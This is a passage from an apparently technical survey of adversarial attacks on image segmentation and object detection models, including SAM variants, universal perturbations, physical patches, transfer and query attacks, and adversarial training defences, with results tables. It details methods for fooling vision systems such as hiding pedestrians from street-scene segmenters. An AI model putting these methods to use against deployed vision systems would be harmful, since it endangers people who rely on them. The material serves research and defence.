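δ ← Π( δ − α · sign( (1/m) · Σₖ ∇L(xₖ + δ, target mapₖ) ) )

Suppose the gradients from three images at one pixel value are 4, −1 and −1. Their mean is about 0.67, so the attack lowers that value by one step, which helps on the first image and hurts slightly on the other two. Metzen and colleagues took 60 steps of one level each. They also dropped any pixel that already had the desired label with a confidence above 0.75, for much the same reason that DAG drops the targets it has corrupted.

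A pattern with as many adjustable values as the image, about 1.6 million for 1,024 by 512 pixels in three colours, can fit the training images too closely and fail on new ones. To limit this, Metzen and colleagues optimised a smaller tile and repeated it across the image. A 512 by 512 tile appears twice, so there are half as many values and each must work in two places. Smaller tiles hid more pedestrians in new images but also changed more of the background. The static goal needed no tiling, probably because all the training images share one target map.

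They tested both goals on an FCN network with an mIoU of 64.8 on Cityscapes. They computed the patterns from up to 2,975 training images and measured the results on the 500 validation images, which the attack had not used.

| Budget in levels | Pixels matching the imposed scene | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Other pixels unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.9% | 34% | 94% |
| 5 | 80.3% | 81% | 85% |
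| 10 | 91.0% | 92% | 86% |
| 20 | 96.3% | 93% | 87% |

Part of the match at the smallest budget was probably there before the attack, since most street scenes have road at the bottom and buildings at the sides. The results at 10 levels are much harder to explain that way. Even a fully successful attack with this goal doesn't make every label wrong, because a road pixel that is also road in the imposed scene keeps its correct label.

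Pedestrians cover few pixels, so hiding them required weighting the loss heavily toward them. When all pixels counted equally, the pattern hid only 41% of pedestrian pixels. The table uses a weight of 0.9999 for pedestrian pixels and 0.0001 for the rest. With these weights, a perturbation of 10 levels also changes the predicted labels of 14% of the other pixels, or roughly 70,000 per image. Metzen and colleagues concede that a person who looked closely would probably become suspicious. Most of this damage comes from reusing one pattern, since perturbations computed separately for each image hid pedestrians and preserved the other labels almost perfectly.

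The static pattern looks like a faint drawing of the scene it imposes. When Metzen and colleagues fed the pattern alone to the network, the output strongly resembled that scene. The patterns also worked on CamVid, another street dataset, where 78% of pixels matched the imposed scene. On a different network, PSPNet, the static pattern cut the mIoU from 75.8 to 8.8 but did not produce the chosen scene.

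The attacker must be able to change the digital image exactly, which Metzen and colleagues name as the main obstacle to a physical attack. *The Translucent Patch* (Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues, 2020) also aimed to hide one class, but used a translucent sticker on the camera lens. The sticker kept detectors from finding 42.27% of stop signs, while they still found nearly 80% of the other objects.

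### Masks without class labels

Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) takes an image and a prompt, such as a click or a box, and returns a mask of the object there, without a class label. It computes one number for each pixel and includes the pixel in the mask if the number is above zero. The only possible error at a pixel is therefore to wrongly include it in the mask or wrongly leave it out.

Prompts give the attacker more outputs to corrupt. In a photograph of a can and a spoon, a click on the can returns one mask and a click on the spoon another. To corrupt every output, the attacker must corrupt the mask for any prompt a user might give, without knowing the prompt in advance.

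In *SAM Meets UAP*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attacked SAM with a perturbation budget of 10 levels and measured success as the mIoU between the masks it returned before and after the attack. An ordinary attack on a single image reduced the mIoU to 0. When they switched to a new training image at every step to make the pattern universal, the mIoU on unseen images was 59.50, compared with 86.97 for random noise. They attribute the weaker result to the changing target, since each new image has a different mask to destroy. Metzen and colleagues avoided this problem by using a static target. They also averaged the gradient over all their images before each step, which this baseline did not do.

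Han and colleagues got the figure down to 15.01 by ignoring the masks. Their method adjusts the pattern until SAM's image encoder, which turns an image into features, gives nearly the same features for the pattern alone as for the pattern added to a photograph. The pattern then largely determines the features, whatever the photograph shows. The resulting masks were too small with point prompts and too large with box prompts.

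In *DarkSAM*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2024) kept the masks in the loss. Because the attacker doesn't know which prompt will be used, they gave SAM a set of random prompts for each training image and merged the resulting masks into one mask of everything SAM found. The attack pushes SAM's output values below zero inside this mask and above zero outside it. Another loss term concentrates the changes in fine texture, on which SAM relies more than on shape. They computed the perturbation on only 100 images. On 2,000 test images from SA-1B, SAM's own dataset, the mIoU with the true objects fell from 77.21 to 0.14 for point prompts and from 89.41 to 5.19 for box prompts.

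Box prompts gave SAM more protection when the test images came from another dataset. With the SA-1B pattern, SAM's mIoU on COCO was 27.38 with box prompts and 0.91 with point prompts. A box marks roughly where the object's edges are, so the model probably needs less information from the damaged image.

### SAM2 and its memory

SAM2 segments video. The user marks an object in the first frame, and the model follows it through the rest using a memory bank of features from earlier frames. In *Vanish into Thin Air*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that this design made older attacks much weaker. DarkSAM removed 98.25% of SAM's score on two video datasets but only 22.26% of SAM2's. Attacking only the first frame had little effect even with a budget of 32 levels, and attacking a single frame in the middle also had little effect.

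Their attack, UAP-SAM2, adds the same pattern to every frame and has three aims:

- It confuses object and background in the output mask, using a random prompt in each of 256 regions of the frame.
- It moves the image encoder's features away from those of the clean frame.
- It makes the features of consecutive frames unlike each other, so that the memory no longer matches the current frame.

Most of the loss acts on the image encoder, which processes the frame without using the prompt. The last two terms have the wrong sign in the paper's formulas. Minimising them as printed would make the features more alike, so the paper's written description is more reliable.

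The tests used a perturbation budget of 10 levels and three video datasets, YouTube-VOS, DAVIS and MOSE. SAM2 averages an mIoU above 76 on clean data. With point prompts, the attack lowered the smallest SAM2 model's mIoU to 37.03 on YouTube-VOS, 42.47 on DAVIS and 33.67 on MOSE. With box prompts, it lowered mIoU to between 45 and 49. The damage is serious, but far less than DarkSAM did to the first SAM, where the attack succeeded almost completely.

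The special design accounts for only part of the drop in score. A plain universal version of PGD, trained with the same settings, lowered the YouTube-VOS score to 42.59, less than six points above the result with the special design. The specially designed attack beat the best competitor by about 10 points on DAVIS and 17 on MOSE. Zhou and colleagues warn that it may not work on traditional segmentation models, which output class labels, and that its effect on other kinds of segmentation model is unknown.

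### SAM3 and text prompts

SAM3 also accepts a short phrase, such as "white car", and returns a mask for every matching object. This brings back something like a class label, because the model must determine whether the named object is in the image. It computes one presence probability for the phrase and multiplies it by each candidate mask's probability. If a mask has a probability of 0.9 but the presence probability is 0.1, the final score is 0.09, and SAM3 discards the mask even if it fits the object well.

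Wang, Zhang and Yang (August 2026) attacked this product directly in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*. Their attack, UCD, lowers the highest final scores, shrinks the surviving masks, moves them away from the clean masks, and disturbs the image features that all prompts share. They computed the pattern on 100 images with up to four phrases each and a budget of 8 levels. Over five datasets, including LVIS, RefCOCO and OpenImages, mask AP (average precision based on mask overlap instead of box overlap) fell from 59.43 to 18.73. They give no mIoU.

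Lowering only the presence probability did almost no damage, leaving a mask AP of 57.34, while lowering only the candidates' own probabilities left 37.45. The full attack needed both, and removing the feature term weakened it more than removing any other term. The attack was also weaker when trained with one phrase per image instead of four (mask AP 46.00) or with a budget of 4 levels (56.73).

UCD only makes SAM3 miss things that are in the image. Wang and colleagues exclude the opposite error, in which the model finds things that are absent, because their loss is not meaningful for it. Like the other attacks in this group, UCD needs full access to the model while the attacker computes the pattern.

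AdvPCS, an attack from September 2026, uses a single pattern against clicks, boxes and phrases. To find the prompts that are hardest to defeat, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, try several clicks, boxes of different sizes and paraphrases written by a language model for each object, and keep those for which SAM3 is most confident. The attack then pushes the presence score and the scores of individual candidates towards a probability of 1%. For video, it also pushes the frame-to-frame changes in SAM3's memory away from those in the clean video. The perturbation budget is 10 levels, and all the training images come from SA-Co, the dataset released with SAM3. The table gives SAM3's mIoU.

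| Prompt and test data | Video, clean | Video, attacked | Images, clean | Images, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, SA-Co | 68.48 | 0.00 | 87.54 | 0.07 |
| Point, YouTube-VOS | 85.29 | 6.29 | 74.17 | 0.09 |
| Point, MOSE | 69.12 | 8.17 | 78.90 | 0.84 |
| Point, DAVIS | 69.73 | 7.89 | 68.21 | 0.32 |
| Box, YouTube-VOS | 88.28 | 39.62 | 88.19 | 4.18 |
| Box, MOSE | 75.15 | 25.20 | 86.54 | 7.95 |
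| Box, DAVIS | 88.14 | 41.13 | 87.98 | 3.95 |

The zero for text prompts is the most striking result and also the least tested, because Zhou and colleagues tried phrases only on the dataset that supplied the training images. Box prompts in video held up best, although the loss gives them five times the weight of other prompts. More user input also helps, as the average video score under attack rose from 7.45 with one click to 19.71 with five. Zhou and colleagues state two limits. The prompt search needs extra computation, and the attack focuses on SAM3's presence scores, so it may not work on SAM, SAM2 or conventional segmentation models.

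A newer attack, AUV, suggests why box prompts were difficult in video. In *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (November 2026), Shen, Liu and Ding observed that a mask can be empty because its values are below zero, while those values still faintly trace the object. SAM3 stores the values in its memory and can recover the object later. AUV corrupts the memory of the first frame, then flattens the features that SAM3 computes from its memory in later frames. SAM3 stores nearly the same features for clicks, boxes and drawn masks, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 (1 means that they point in the same direction).

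At 10 levels, AUV reduced SAM3's J&F score on DAVIS with box prompts from 89.1 to 7.6, while UAP-SAM2, retrained on SAM3 with the same settings, reduced it only to 47.4. J&F averages the mask's IoU and a measure of its outline's accuracy. The training needs full access to the model, and Shen and colleagues expect the attack to have less effect on older video models that have no memory.

Rankings of these attacks depend heavily on how long each one is trained. In the UCD tests, which used 8 levels and a single pass over 100 images, UAP-SAM2 lowered SAM3's mask AP on RefCOCO only from 57.30 to 56.63. In the AUV tests, which used 10 levels and ten passes over a large video dataset, it lowered the mIoU from 60.9 to 32.1. Mask AP and mIoU are different metrics, but a gap this large suggests that UCD's short training schedule made competing attacks look weaker than they are.

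### A visible patch that hides everything else

An attacker who cannot alter the digital image can put something visible in front of the camera instead. In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) computed one square patch that stops YOLOv3 from detecting objects elsewhere in the picture, without covering them. They ran PGD on the detector's loss and randomly moved, rotated, resized and dimmed the patch during training so that it works in many positions. The patch fills between about 4% and 8% of the image. On COCO it lowered the mAP from 55.4 to 13.8 when YOLOv3 kept nearly all its boxes, and from 40.9 to 7.2 at the confidence cut-off of 0.5 used for live video. The paper's summary, a drop from 55.4 to single digits, combines the starting score of the first setting with the final score of the second. An earlier patch from *DPatch* (2018) left an mAP of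 39.6 in the first setting once Lee and Kolter restricted it to colours that an image can contain, and they found it only slightly more effective than a random picture. Covering part of the scene may therefore explain about a third of the fall. Printed on ordinary paper and held up to a webcam, their patch also suppressed detections of moving objects. It was weaker against distant objects and failed on those that YOLOv3 detected most confidently, and they give no success rate for this test.

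## Attacking detectors whose internals the attacker cannot see

Most of the attacks described so far need the gradients of the model they attack, which outsiders rarely have. Whether a perturbation computed on a surrogate also fools another model depends largely on what the two have in common. In tests from 2017 to 2026, sharing a backbone usually mattered more than sharing the design built on top of it.

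### Moving DAG's perturbations to other networks

Xie and colleagues tried this with DAG in 2017. They computed perturbations on each of four Faster R-CNN detectors and added them to the images given to the other three. They also attacked two R-FCN detectors, another two-stage design, with ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 backbones. The table gives mAP on 4,952 Pascal VOC images.

| Perturbation computed on | ZFNet | ZFNet, more data | VGG | VGG, more data | R-FCN, 50 layers | R-FCN, 101 layers |
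|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.70 | 61.07 | 69.14 | 72.07 | 76.40 | 78.06 |
| ZFNet | 3.61 | 22.15 | 66.01 | 69.47 | 74.01 | 75.87 |
| ZFNet, more data | 13.14 | 1.95 | 64.61 | 68.17 | 72.29 | 74.68 |
| VGG | 56.41 | 59.31 | 5.92 | 48.05 | 72.84 | 74.79 |
| VGG, more data | 56.09 | 58.58 | 31.84 | 3.36 | 70.55 | 72.78 |
| Both "more data" networks, summed | 13.15 | 2.13 | 28.92 | 4.28 | 63.93 | 67.25 |

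The two ZFNet detectors differ only in their training data, and most of the drop in accuracy transfers between them. Perturbations made for the first lowered the second's mAP from 61.07 to 22.15, but lowered the VGG detector's only from 69.14 to 66.01. The larger ZFNet training set contains the smaller one, which could explain some of the transfer, so Xie and colleagues also tested two ZFNet detectors whose training sets shared no images. Perturbations made for one still lowered the other's mAP from 56.03 to 25.40.

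Perturbations also transferred better between segmentation networks that shared a backbone. Those made from the VGG segmentation network cut the mIoU of DeepLab, a stronger segmentation model, from 70.72 to 45.16 when DeepLab also used VGG. When DeepLab used a 101-layer ResNet, they cut it only from 76.11 to 73.98.

Perturbations even transferred between segmentation and detection, and sharing a backbone helped the attacker more than sharing a task. On a set of 687 images, perturbations from the VGG segmentation network lowered the VGG detector's mAP from 68.88 to 56.33, while those from the ZFNet detector lowered it only to 66.63.

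Because a perturbation computed on one backbone hardly affects networks with another, Xie and colleagues reasoned that an attacker could add several together without much interference. They summed four, from two detectors and two segmentation networks, and attacked the 101-layer R-FCN, which they had not used to compute any of the four. Its mAP fell from 80.20 to 64.52. That test used only 110 images, but the last row of the table, which covers the full test set, supports the result. The two perturbations in that row lowered the mAP of the 50-layer R-FCN by 4.1 and 5.9 points separately and by 12.5 points together.

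The sum of several perturbations is also larger than a single one. By the paper's measure of visibility, the sum of four averaged 0.0040, compared with 0.0015 to 0.0030 for single perturbations. Shuffling the summed perturbation removed nearly all its effect, so the gain doesn't come from added noise. But Xie and colleagues did not compare a sum with one perturbation scaled up to the same size, so the gain from combining networks may be smaller than it looks.

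Later tests confirmed that DAG transfers poorly. In *Transferable Adversarial Examples for Anchor Free Object Detection* (2021), DAG perturbations computed on Faster R-CNN had very little effect on SSD300 and on CenterNet, a detector without anchors, and JPEG compression weakened them. This is probably partly because DAG stops as soon as it fools the surrogate, which leaves no margin for a model that responds slightly differently.

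### Attacks built to transfer

In 2018, Wei and colleagues trained a generator, a network that outputs the attacked image, with one loss that lowers class scores and another that distorts the backbone's feature maps. The resulting images fooled both Faster R-CNN and SSD.

*Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (Cai, Xie and colleagues, 2021) introduces CAA, an attack that exploits detectors' use of the rest of a scene. For example, a detector is more likely to label an object as a monitor if a keyboard and a mouse are beside it. CAA chooses a wrong label for an object and alters the surrounding objects to fit that label, using statistics on which objects occur together and on their usual positions and sizes. It computes the perturbation on several surrogates at once. On other detectors, it beat earlier attacks by up to 20 percentage points.

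EBAD, by Cai, Tan and Asif (2023), in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, concentrates on how to combine the surrogates. The attacker lowers a weighted sum of their losses:

L = Σₘ αₘ · L(x + δ, y; θₘ)

Here θₘ are the parameters of surrogate m and αₘ is its weight. Suppose one surrogate's loss is 40 and another's is 2. With equal weights, the first supplies 95% of the total and can dominate the gradient. Weights of 0.05 and 0.95 make the two contributions about equal. Cai and colleagues found this kind of balancing critical. EBAD then queries the attacked model and adjusts the weights according to its response. Cai and colleagues also produced single perturbations that fooled several detectors and segmentation models at once.

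OSFD, published by Ding and colleagues in 2024, needs only one surrogate. It suppresses the strongest features of an object and amplifies the features around it, so the detector reports objects that are not there. The attack also uses altered copies of the image, which should keep the perturbation from fitting only the surrogate. Unlike CAA and EBAD, it does not target a particular wrong label.

### Seven detectors under the same attacks

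Winter and colleagues compared CAA, EBAD, OSFD and Phantom Sponges in February 2026. Earlier comparisons were unreliable because each paper used its own images, detectors and definition of success. EBAD's success rate, for example, counts the images in which one chosen object gets the chosen wrong label, regardless of what happens to the other objects.

The benchmark has seven detectors, all trained on COCO and tested on the Pascal VOC 2007 test set. They are YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN, DETR, DINO, two one-stage detectors without anchors (FCOS and YOLOX), and Mask R-CNN, a version of Faster R-CNN that also outputs object masks. Mask R-CNN and DINO use Swin, a backbone made of attention layers, and the other five use convolutional backbones.

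CAA and EBAD use YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN as surrogates. Winter and colleagues ran OSFD three times, once each with YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN as the surrogate, and computed the Phantom Sponges pattern on YOLOv3. EBAD needs the queried model's loss, which a public service would not normally reveal. In the benchmark, EBAD queried one of its own surrogates, and the other five detectors received only the finished images.

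### Why the budget misjudges visibility

The budget means something different in each of the three attacks. In EBAD, a budget of 10 means that no pixel value changes by more than 10 levels. In CAA, the budget limits only the change made in each step, so the largest total change averaged 43.5 levels. In OSFD, the largest change reached 7 levels with a budget of 5.

With CAA's budget set to 10, Faster R-CNN lost 89.0% of its mAP in the benchmark. Nguyen and colleagues limited every attack they tested to a budget of 10 levels and ten steps, and measured a loss of only about 16% on COCO, although Faster R-CNN was again one of CAA's surrogates. The datasets and step counts differ, but the size of the perturbation probably explains much of the gap.

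Even a correctly measured l-infinity norm is a poor guide to visibility, because it records only the single largest change. An attack that moves one pixel by 50 levels has a larger norm than one that moves every pixel by 30. Winter and colleagues therefore also report LPIPS, which feeds the original and perturbed images through a trained classifier and measures the distance between the resulting internal features. Identical images score 0. After looking at examples, they judged perturbations below 0.2 hardly visible and those above 0.3 clearly visible.

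| Attack | Largest change, in levels | LPIPS | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA, budget 10 | 43.5 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| CAA, budget 30 | 56.1 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| EBAD, budget 10 | 10 | 0.11 | 0.86 |
| EBAD, budget 30 | 30 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| OSFD from YOLOv3 | 7 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| OSFD from Faster R-CNN | 7 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Phantom Sponges | 90.0 | 0.23 | 0.74 |

At a budget of 30, CAA has a much larger maximum change than EBAD but is less visible by both perceptual measures. Winter and colleagues give OSFD as their most compelling case, since it has the smallest maximum change but a higher LPIPS than EBAD at 10 levels. That comparison is weaker than it looks because they measured OSFD's maximum change at the size the attack works on, but its LPIPS after resizing the image back, which also changes pixels. The reported l2 norm for OSFD from YOLOv3 is about 8,300, but changes of at most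 7 levels could produce no more than about 6,100, even on a 500 by 500 image.

All these perturbations are far larger than DAG's. On a typical Pascal VOC image, their l2 norms correspond to an average change of roughly 6 to 16 levels per colour value, compared with less than half a level for the 2017 detection attacks. The newer attacks therefore transfer better partly because they change the image more.

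### Which detectors the attacks reach

The table shows the percentage of its clean mAP that each detector lost. CAA and EBAD use a budget of 30, and the EBAD column shows the version that queried YOLOv3. An asterisk marks detectors whose gradients the attack used.

| Detector and backbone | Clean mAP | CAA | EBAD | OSFD from YOLOv3 | OSFD from Faster R-CNN | OSFD from Mask R-CNN | Phantom Sponges |
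|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, DarkNet-53 | 75.8 | 92.1* | 74.5* | 91.3* | 70.4 | 67.3 | 16.0* |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 79.3 | 95.7* | 72.5* | 90.7 | 95.7* | 89.8 | 17.2 |
| FCOS, ResNet-50 | 78.9 | 41.2 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 | 18.8 |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 | 18.4 |
| Mask R-CNN, Swin-T | 86.9 | 15.8 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 77.6 | 99.4* | 10.9 |
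| YOLOX, CSPNet | 87.5 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 | 19.1 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 89.6 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 | 2.3 |

CAA and EBAD are strong against their own surrogates and much weaker against other detectors. DETR and FCOS, which share a ResNet-50 backbone with the Faster R-CNN surrogate, lost between 39% and 55% of their mAP, while the other three detectors lost less than 20%. OSFD transfers far better. Its perturbations, computed on YOLOv3 alone, removed at least 84% of the mAP from every detector except DINO. They are also less visible than those of the other two attacks at these settings. OSFD took 44 seconds per image, compared with 17 for EBAD and 84 for CAA.

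Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based detectors, but the table supports this only for DINO. DETR is also a detection transformer, and it lost 93.4% to OSFD perturbations computed on Faster R-CNN. Mask R-CNN with an attention backbone lost 85.5% to OSFD perturbations computed on the entirely convolutional YOLOv3. Because DINO is the only resistant model, the benchmark can't show which of its features protects it.

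The paper's text also gives DINO's largest loss as 27.3%, but its table shows a loss of 40.2% when the surrogate was Mask R-CNN. That fits the pattern from 2017, since both models have Swin backbones, though DINO's is much larger. DINO still had an mAP of about 54 after that attack, so OSFD did not come close to disabling it.

### Boxes and labels scored apart

The benchmark also uses the two scores described earlier, one for boxes regardless of label and one for the share of real objects both found and correctly labelled. On Faster R-CNN, EBAD cut the box score by 21.3% and the share of correctly labelled objects by 52.9%, as expected from an attack on labels. CAA cut them by 59.7% and 80.7%, probably because its changes to the surrounding scene also create false boxes.

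With OSFD the order reverses. On YOLOv3 the box score fell by 93.5%, but the share of correct objects fell by only 70.2%, from 85.8% to about 26%. False boxes explain the difference, because they lower the box score but don't affect the share of correct objects. YOLOv3 still found and correctly named about a quarter of the objects after an attack that removed 91.3% of its mAP. DINO did so for 79% of objects under the attack that hurt it most. These attacks corrupt fewer labels than their effect on mAP suggests.

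The share of correct objects falls when the detector misses an object entirely as well as when it mislabels one, although Winter and colleagues present the measure as independent of localisation. The published rows for FCOS and Mask R-CNN are identical in all sixteen numbers even though the two detectors have different mAPs, so at least one row must be a mistake and neither is safe to use.

### Resisting transfer and resisting attack

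A detector can resist perturbations transferred from another model and still be easy to attack directly. TOG's untargeted perturbations reduced the mAP of the YOLOv3 released with it to 1.88. When Winter and colleagues gave the same images to the YOLOv3 in MMDetection, a widely used collection of detectors, its mAP fell only from 75.84 to 59.47. The other forms of TOG left that model's mAP between 66 and 71. Sharing an architecture therefore does not guarantee that an attack transfers.

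MMDetection's YOLOv3 is still vulnerable when the attack uses that model's gradients. Nguyen and colleagues rewrote TOG to run on MMDetection's models and attacked them directly, with ten steps and a perturbation budget of 10 levels. YOLOv3 lost 60.22% of its mAP on COCO, and Faster R-CNN lost 55.59%.

The same holds for DINO, since the white-box attacks of Yahn and colleagues and of Jayasundara and colleagues reduced the mAP of its Swin-L version to below 10. Perturbations computed on DETR also transferred well to a DINO model with the same backbone, so DINO's design does not stop transferred attacks in general.

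Attacks computed on a better surrogate might transfer to the benchmark's DINO as well as those computed on Faster R-CNN did to DETR. Winter and colleagues computed no attacks on a modern detection transformer, partly because the code for CAA, EBAD and OSFD depends on older software that doesn't include such models. They also left out AFOG, which does attack transformers, because resizing undid most of its effect. They acknowledge that YOLOX and DINO may have resisted attacks partly because neither was used as a surrogate.

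### Querying the detector

An attacker without a good surrogate can send altered images to the detector and watch how its output changes. Some attacks have used 5,000 to 100,000 queries per image. Nguyen and colleagues call this impractical because the detector's owner could easily notice so many queries.

BlackCAtt, the tool introduced in *Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, 2025), reduces the search by first hiding parts of the image to find a small set of pixels that is enough to produce the detection. It then changes only pixels in that set and keeps the smallest change that removes the box, alters the label or adds a false object. In its basic form, the attack needs only the detector's boxes and labels.

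In 62.45% of cases, part of this set lay outside the detector's box, so an attacker can sometimes make an object vanish without altering the object itself. When the detector also outputs its confidence, BlackCAtt can guide other attacks. Combining it with SquareAttack, an existing query attack, cut the share of changed values from 98.7% to 7.2% with a similar success rate.

As with DINO, a newer transformer was harder to fool. In preliminary tests, Navaratnarajah and colleagues changed the important pixels inside the box once, using simple operations such as blurring or adding noise. YOLO lost the object in 7.8% of cases and the transformer RT-DETR in 0.10%, though such simple changes are a weak test of robustness. The main experiments also used only images in which the detector found exactly one object, so they do not show whether the method could corrupt many labels at once.

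### Transfer between segmentation models

*SegTrans* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) attributes the poor transfer of attacks between segmentation models to two causes. First, the models use context, so a model can still label an attacked motorcycle correctly because of the rider on it. Second, perturbations fit the image regions the surrogate relies on, and other models rely on different regions.

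SegTrans tries to break both dependencies by hiding most of the image while it computes the gradient. At each step it divides the image into 16 cells, keeps one random 32 by 32 square in each, and blacks out the rest. It uses five such versions, each with different squares, to update a perturbation that covers the whole image. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy and the perturbation budget is 8 levels.

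Song and colleagues tested four convolutional designs, each with three backbones, on Pascal VOC and Cityscapes. They report the fall in mIoU and call it the attack success rate. The table shows some of their Pascal VOC results converted back to mIoU. The surrogate in every row is an FCN with a ResNet-50 backbone.

| Attacked model | Backbone | Clean mIoU | After SegTrans |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN (the surrogate itself) | ResNet-50 | 58.93 | 1.16 |
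| PSPNet | ResNet-50 | 71.54 | 1.68 |
| DeepLabV3+ | ResNet-50 | 71.30 | 2.31 |
| FCN | ResNet-101 | 62.46 | 6.82 |
| FCN | MobileNet | 52.98 | 10.63 |
| DeepLabV3+ | ResNet-101 | 75.62 | 13.02 |
| PSPNet | MobileNet | 66.60 | 16.40 |

The backbone again matters more than the rest of the design. PSPNet and DeepLabV3+ failed almost as completely as the surrogate when they shared its ResNet-50 backbone, while an FCN with a different backbone kept more of its score. Attacks built on a small surrogate transferred less well to larger models. When the surrogate used MobileNet, PSPNet with ResNet-101 kept an mIoU of 42.60.

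Across twelve pairings, SegTrans lowered mIoU by an average of 8.55 points more than EBAD and ran about twice as fast. Much of the mIoU gap may come from larger changes within the same budget, since SegTrans pushes nearly every pixel value to the limit and EBAD does not. Song and colleagues report that the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which falls as an image becomes more distorted, averaged 30.57 decibels for SegTrans and about 37.8 for EBAD. These ratios correspond to typical pixel changes of about 7.6 and 3.3 levels.

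The comparison is fairer at a smaller budget of 4 levels, where SegTrans lowered the mIoU of DeepLabV3+ with ResNet-101 by just over 48 points on average across three surrogates. EBAD, with its typical change of 3.3 levels, lowered it by an average of 47.4 points with the same three. At similar perturbation sizes, the two attacks are therefore about equally strong against this model, although SegTrans is still faster. Song and colleagues did not test models with attention backbones such as SegFormer, so it is unclear whether SegTrans would transfer to them as well as it does between convolutional networks.

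## Adversarial training and sensitivity-limited networks as defences

Most of the models attacked so far had no defence. The most tested defence is adversarial training, in which a model trains on attacked images so that it learns to label them correctly. A newer approach limits how much a network's output can change for a given change in its input.

### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training solves two nested problems:

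min over θ of the average over images of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner problem is the attack, which searches for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer problem is ordinary training on the attacked images. Each update changes the weights, so the trainer must rerun the attack for every batch. With ten steps of PGD, one update takes about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

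The inner attack in adversarial training only approximates the perturbation that maximises the loss. If that attack is weak, the model learns to resist only weak attacks, and testing it with the same attack won't reveal the problem.

For a classifier, L is a single cross-entropy, but for a detector it is the sum of a class loss and a box loss for every object in the image. One perturbation has to raise all these terms together, and they can compete. The box loss and the class loss may have gradients of opposite sign at the same pixel, one object's loss may dominate the rest, or a common class may outweigh a rare one. Much of the early work on detectors tried to keep this competition from weakening the inner attack.

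### Class losses against box losses

*Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) was the first systematic attempt to defend object detectors. In its experiments, attacking only the class loss also misplaced boxes, and attacking only the box loss also caused wrong labels, because both outputs depend on the same backbone. But the gradients of the two losses differed in size and often in direction. For example, if raising a pixel value raises the class loss at a rate of 4 and lowers the box loss at a rate of 5, the gradient of the total loss is −1. An attack on the total loss therefore lowers the pixel value, which reduces the class loss and makes the labels more secure.

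One form of adversarial training for object detectors attacks the class and box losses separately. From a random starting point within the perturbation budget, the trainer takes one step that raises the class loss and, from the same point, one step that raises the box loss. It then trains the detector on whichever image has the higher total loss.

Zhang and Wang adversarially trained SSD on Pascal VOC with a perturbation budget of 8 pixel levels. An ordinary SSD had an mAP of 72.1 on clean images, 1.5 under PGD on the class loss and 0.0 under PGD on the box loss. Their training changed these scores to 48.0, 29.1 and 31.9. Under DAG, an attack not used in training, it raised mAP from 0.3 to 28.5. Training against attacks on the total loss gave lower mAP in every test, including 38.7 on clean images and 18.3 under the class-loss attack. On COCO, their method lowered clean mAP from 39.8 to 27.8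 and raised mAP under RAP, which attacks the class and box losses together, from 2.8 to 16.5.

*Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) found the same difficulty. Attacking the total loss during training worked about as well as, or worse than, attacking the class loss alone, so its method also keeps only the more damaging of the two attacks.

Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, addressed the competition between objects. Their attack caps each object's class loss and box loss at 6, so that no single object can dominate. It then averages the losses within each class before averaging over classes. If 90 of the candidate boxes matched to objects in an image belong to chairs and 10 to a dog, the usual average gives the chairs 90% of the weight, while the class-wise average gives each class half.

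The study tested SSD against ten-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 8 pixel-intensity levels. The table gives mAP, and its second row is the study's own faster version of Zhang and Wang's method.

| Training | VOC, clean | VOC, class-loss attack | VOC, box-loss attack | COCO, clean | COCO, class-loss attack | COCO, box-loss attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 45.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
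| Zhang and Wang | 46.6 | 22.1 | 35.1 | 24.2 | 13.0 | 13.4 |
| Capped per object | 51.8 | 22.9 | 37.2 | 21.1 | 10.0 | 14.0 |
| Capped and averaged by class | 51.3 | 22.4 | 36.7 | 23.7 | 14.2 | 15.5 |

Averaging by class helps on COCO but not on Pascal VOC. Chen and colleagues say this is because a typical Pascal VOC image contains few classes to balance. Under attack, the gains over Zhang and Wang's method are at most about two points. Capping the losses produced a larger gain in clean accuracy on Pascal VOC, recovering about five points.

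Their DAG test is not informative because their version of the attack was probably much weaker than the original. The class-averaged model scored 50.3 under it, almost its clean score, but the undefended SSD also scored 29.1. In Zhang and Wang's tests, DAG reduced an undefended SSD to 0.3.

### RobustDet and the smaller step

These methods all lowered clean mAP on Pascal VOC by more than 20 points. In *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, Dong, Wei and Lin (2022) attributed this drop to a conflict between learning from clean images and learning from attacked ones. They took an adversarially trained detector, trained it a little further on one kind of image, and measured the loss on the other kind. For most images, training on attacked versions raised the loss on clean ones, and vice versa.

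Their detector, RobustDet, handles the two kinds of image with different filters. A small network called the discriminator first looks at the image and outputs a set of weights π₁ to π_M that sum to one. Each convolution then uses a blend of M stored filters:

filter = π₁ · θ₁ + π₂ · θ₂ + … + π_M · θ_M

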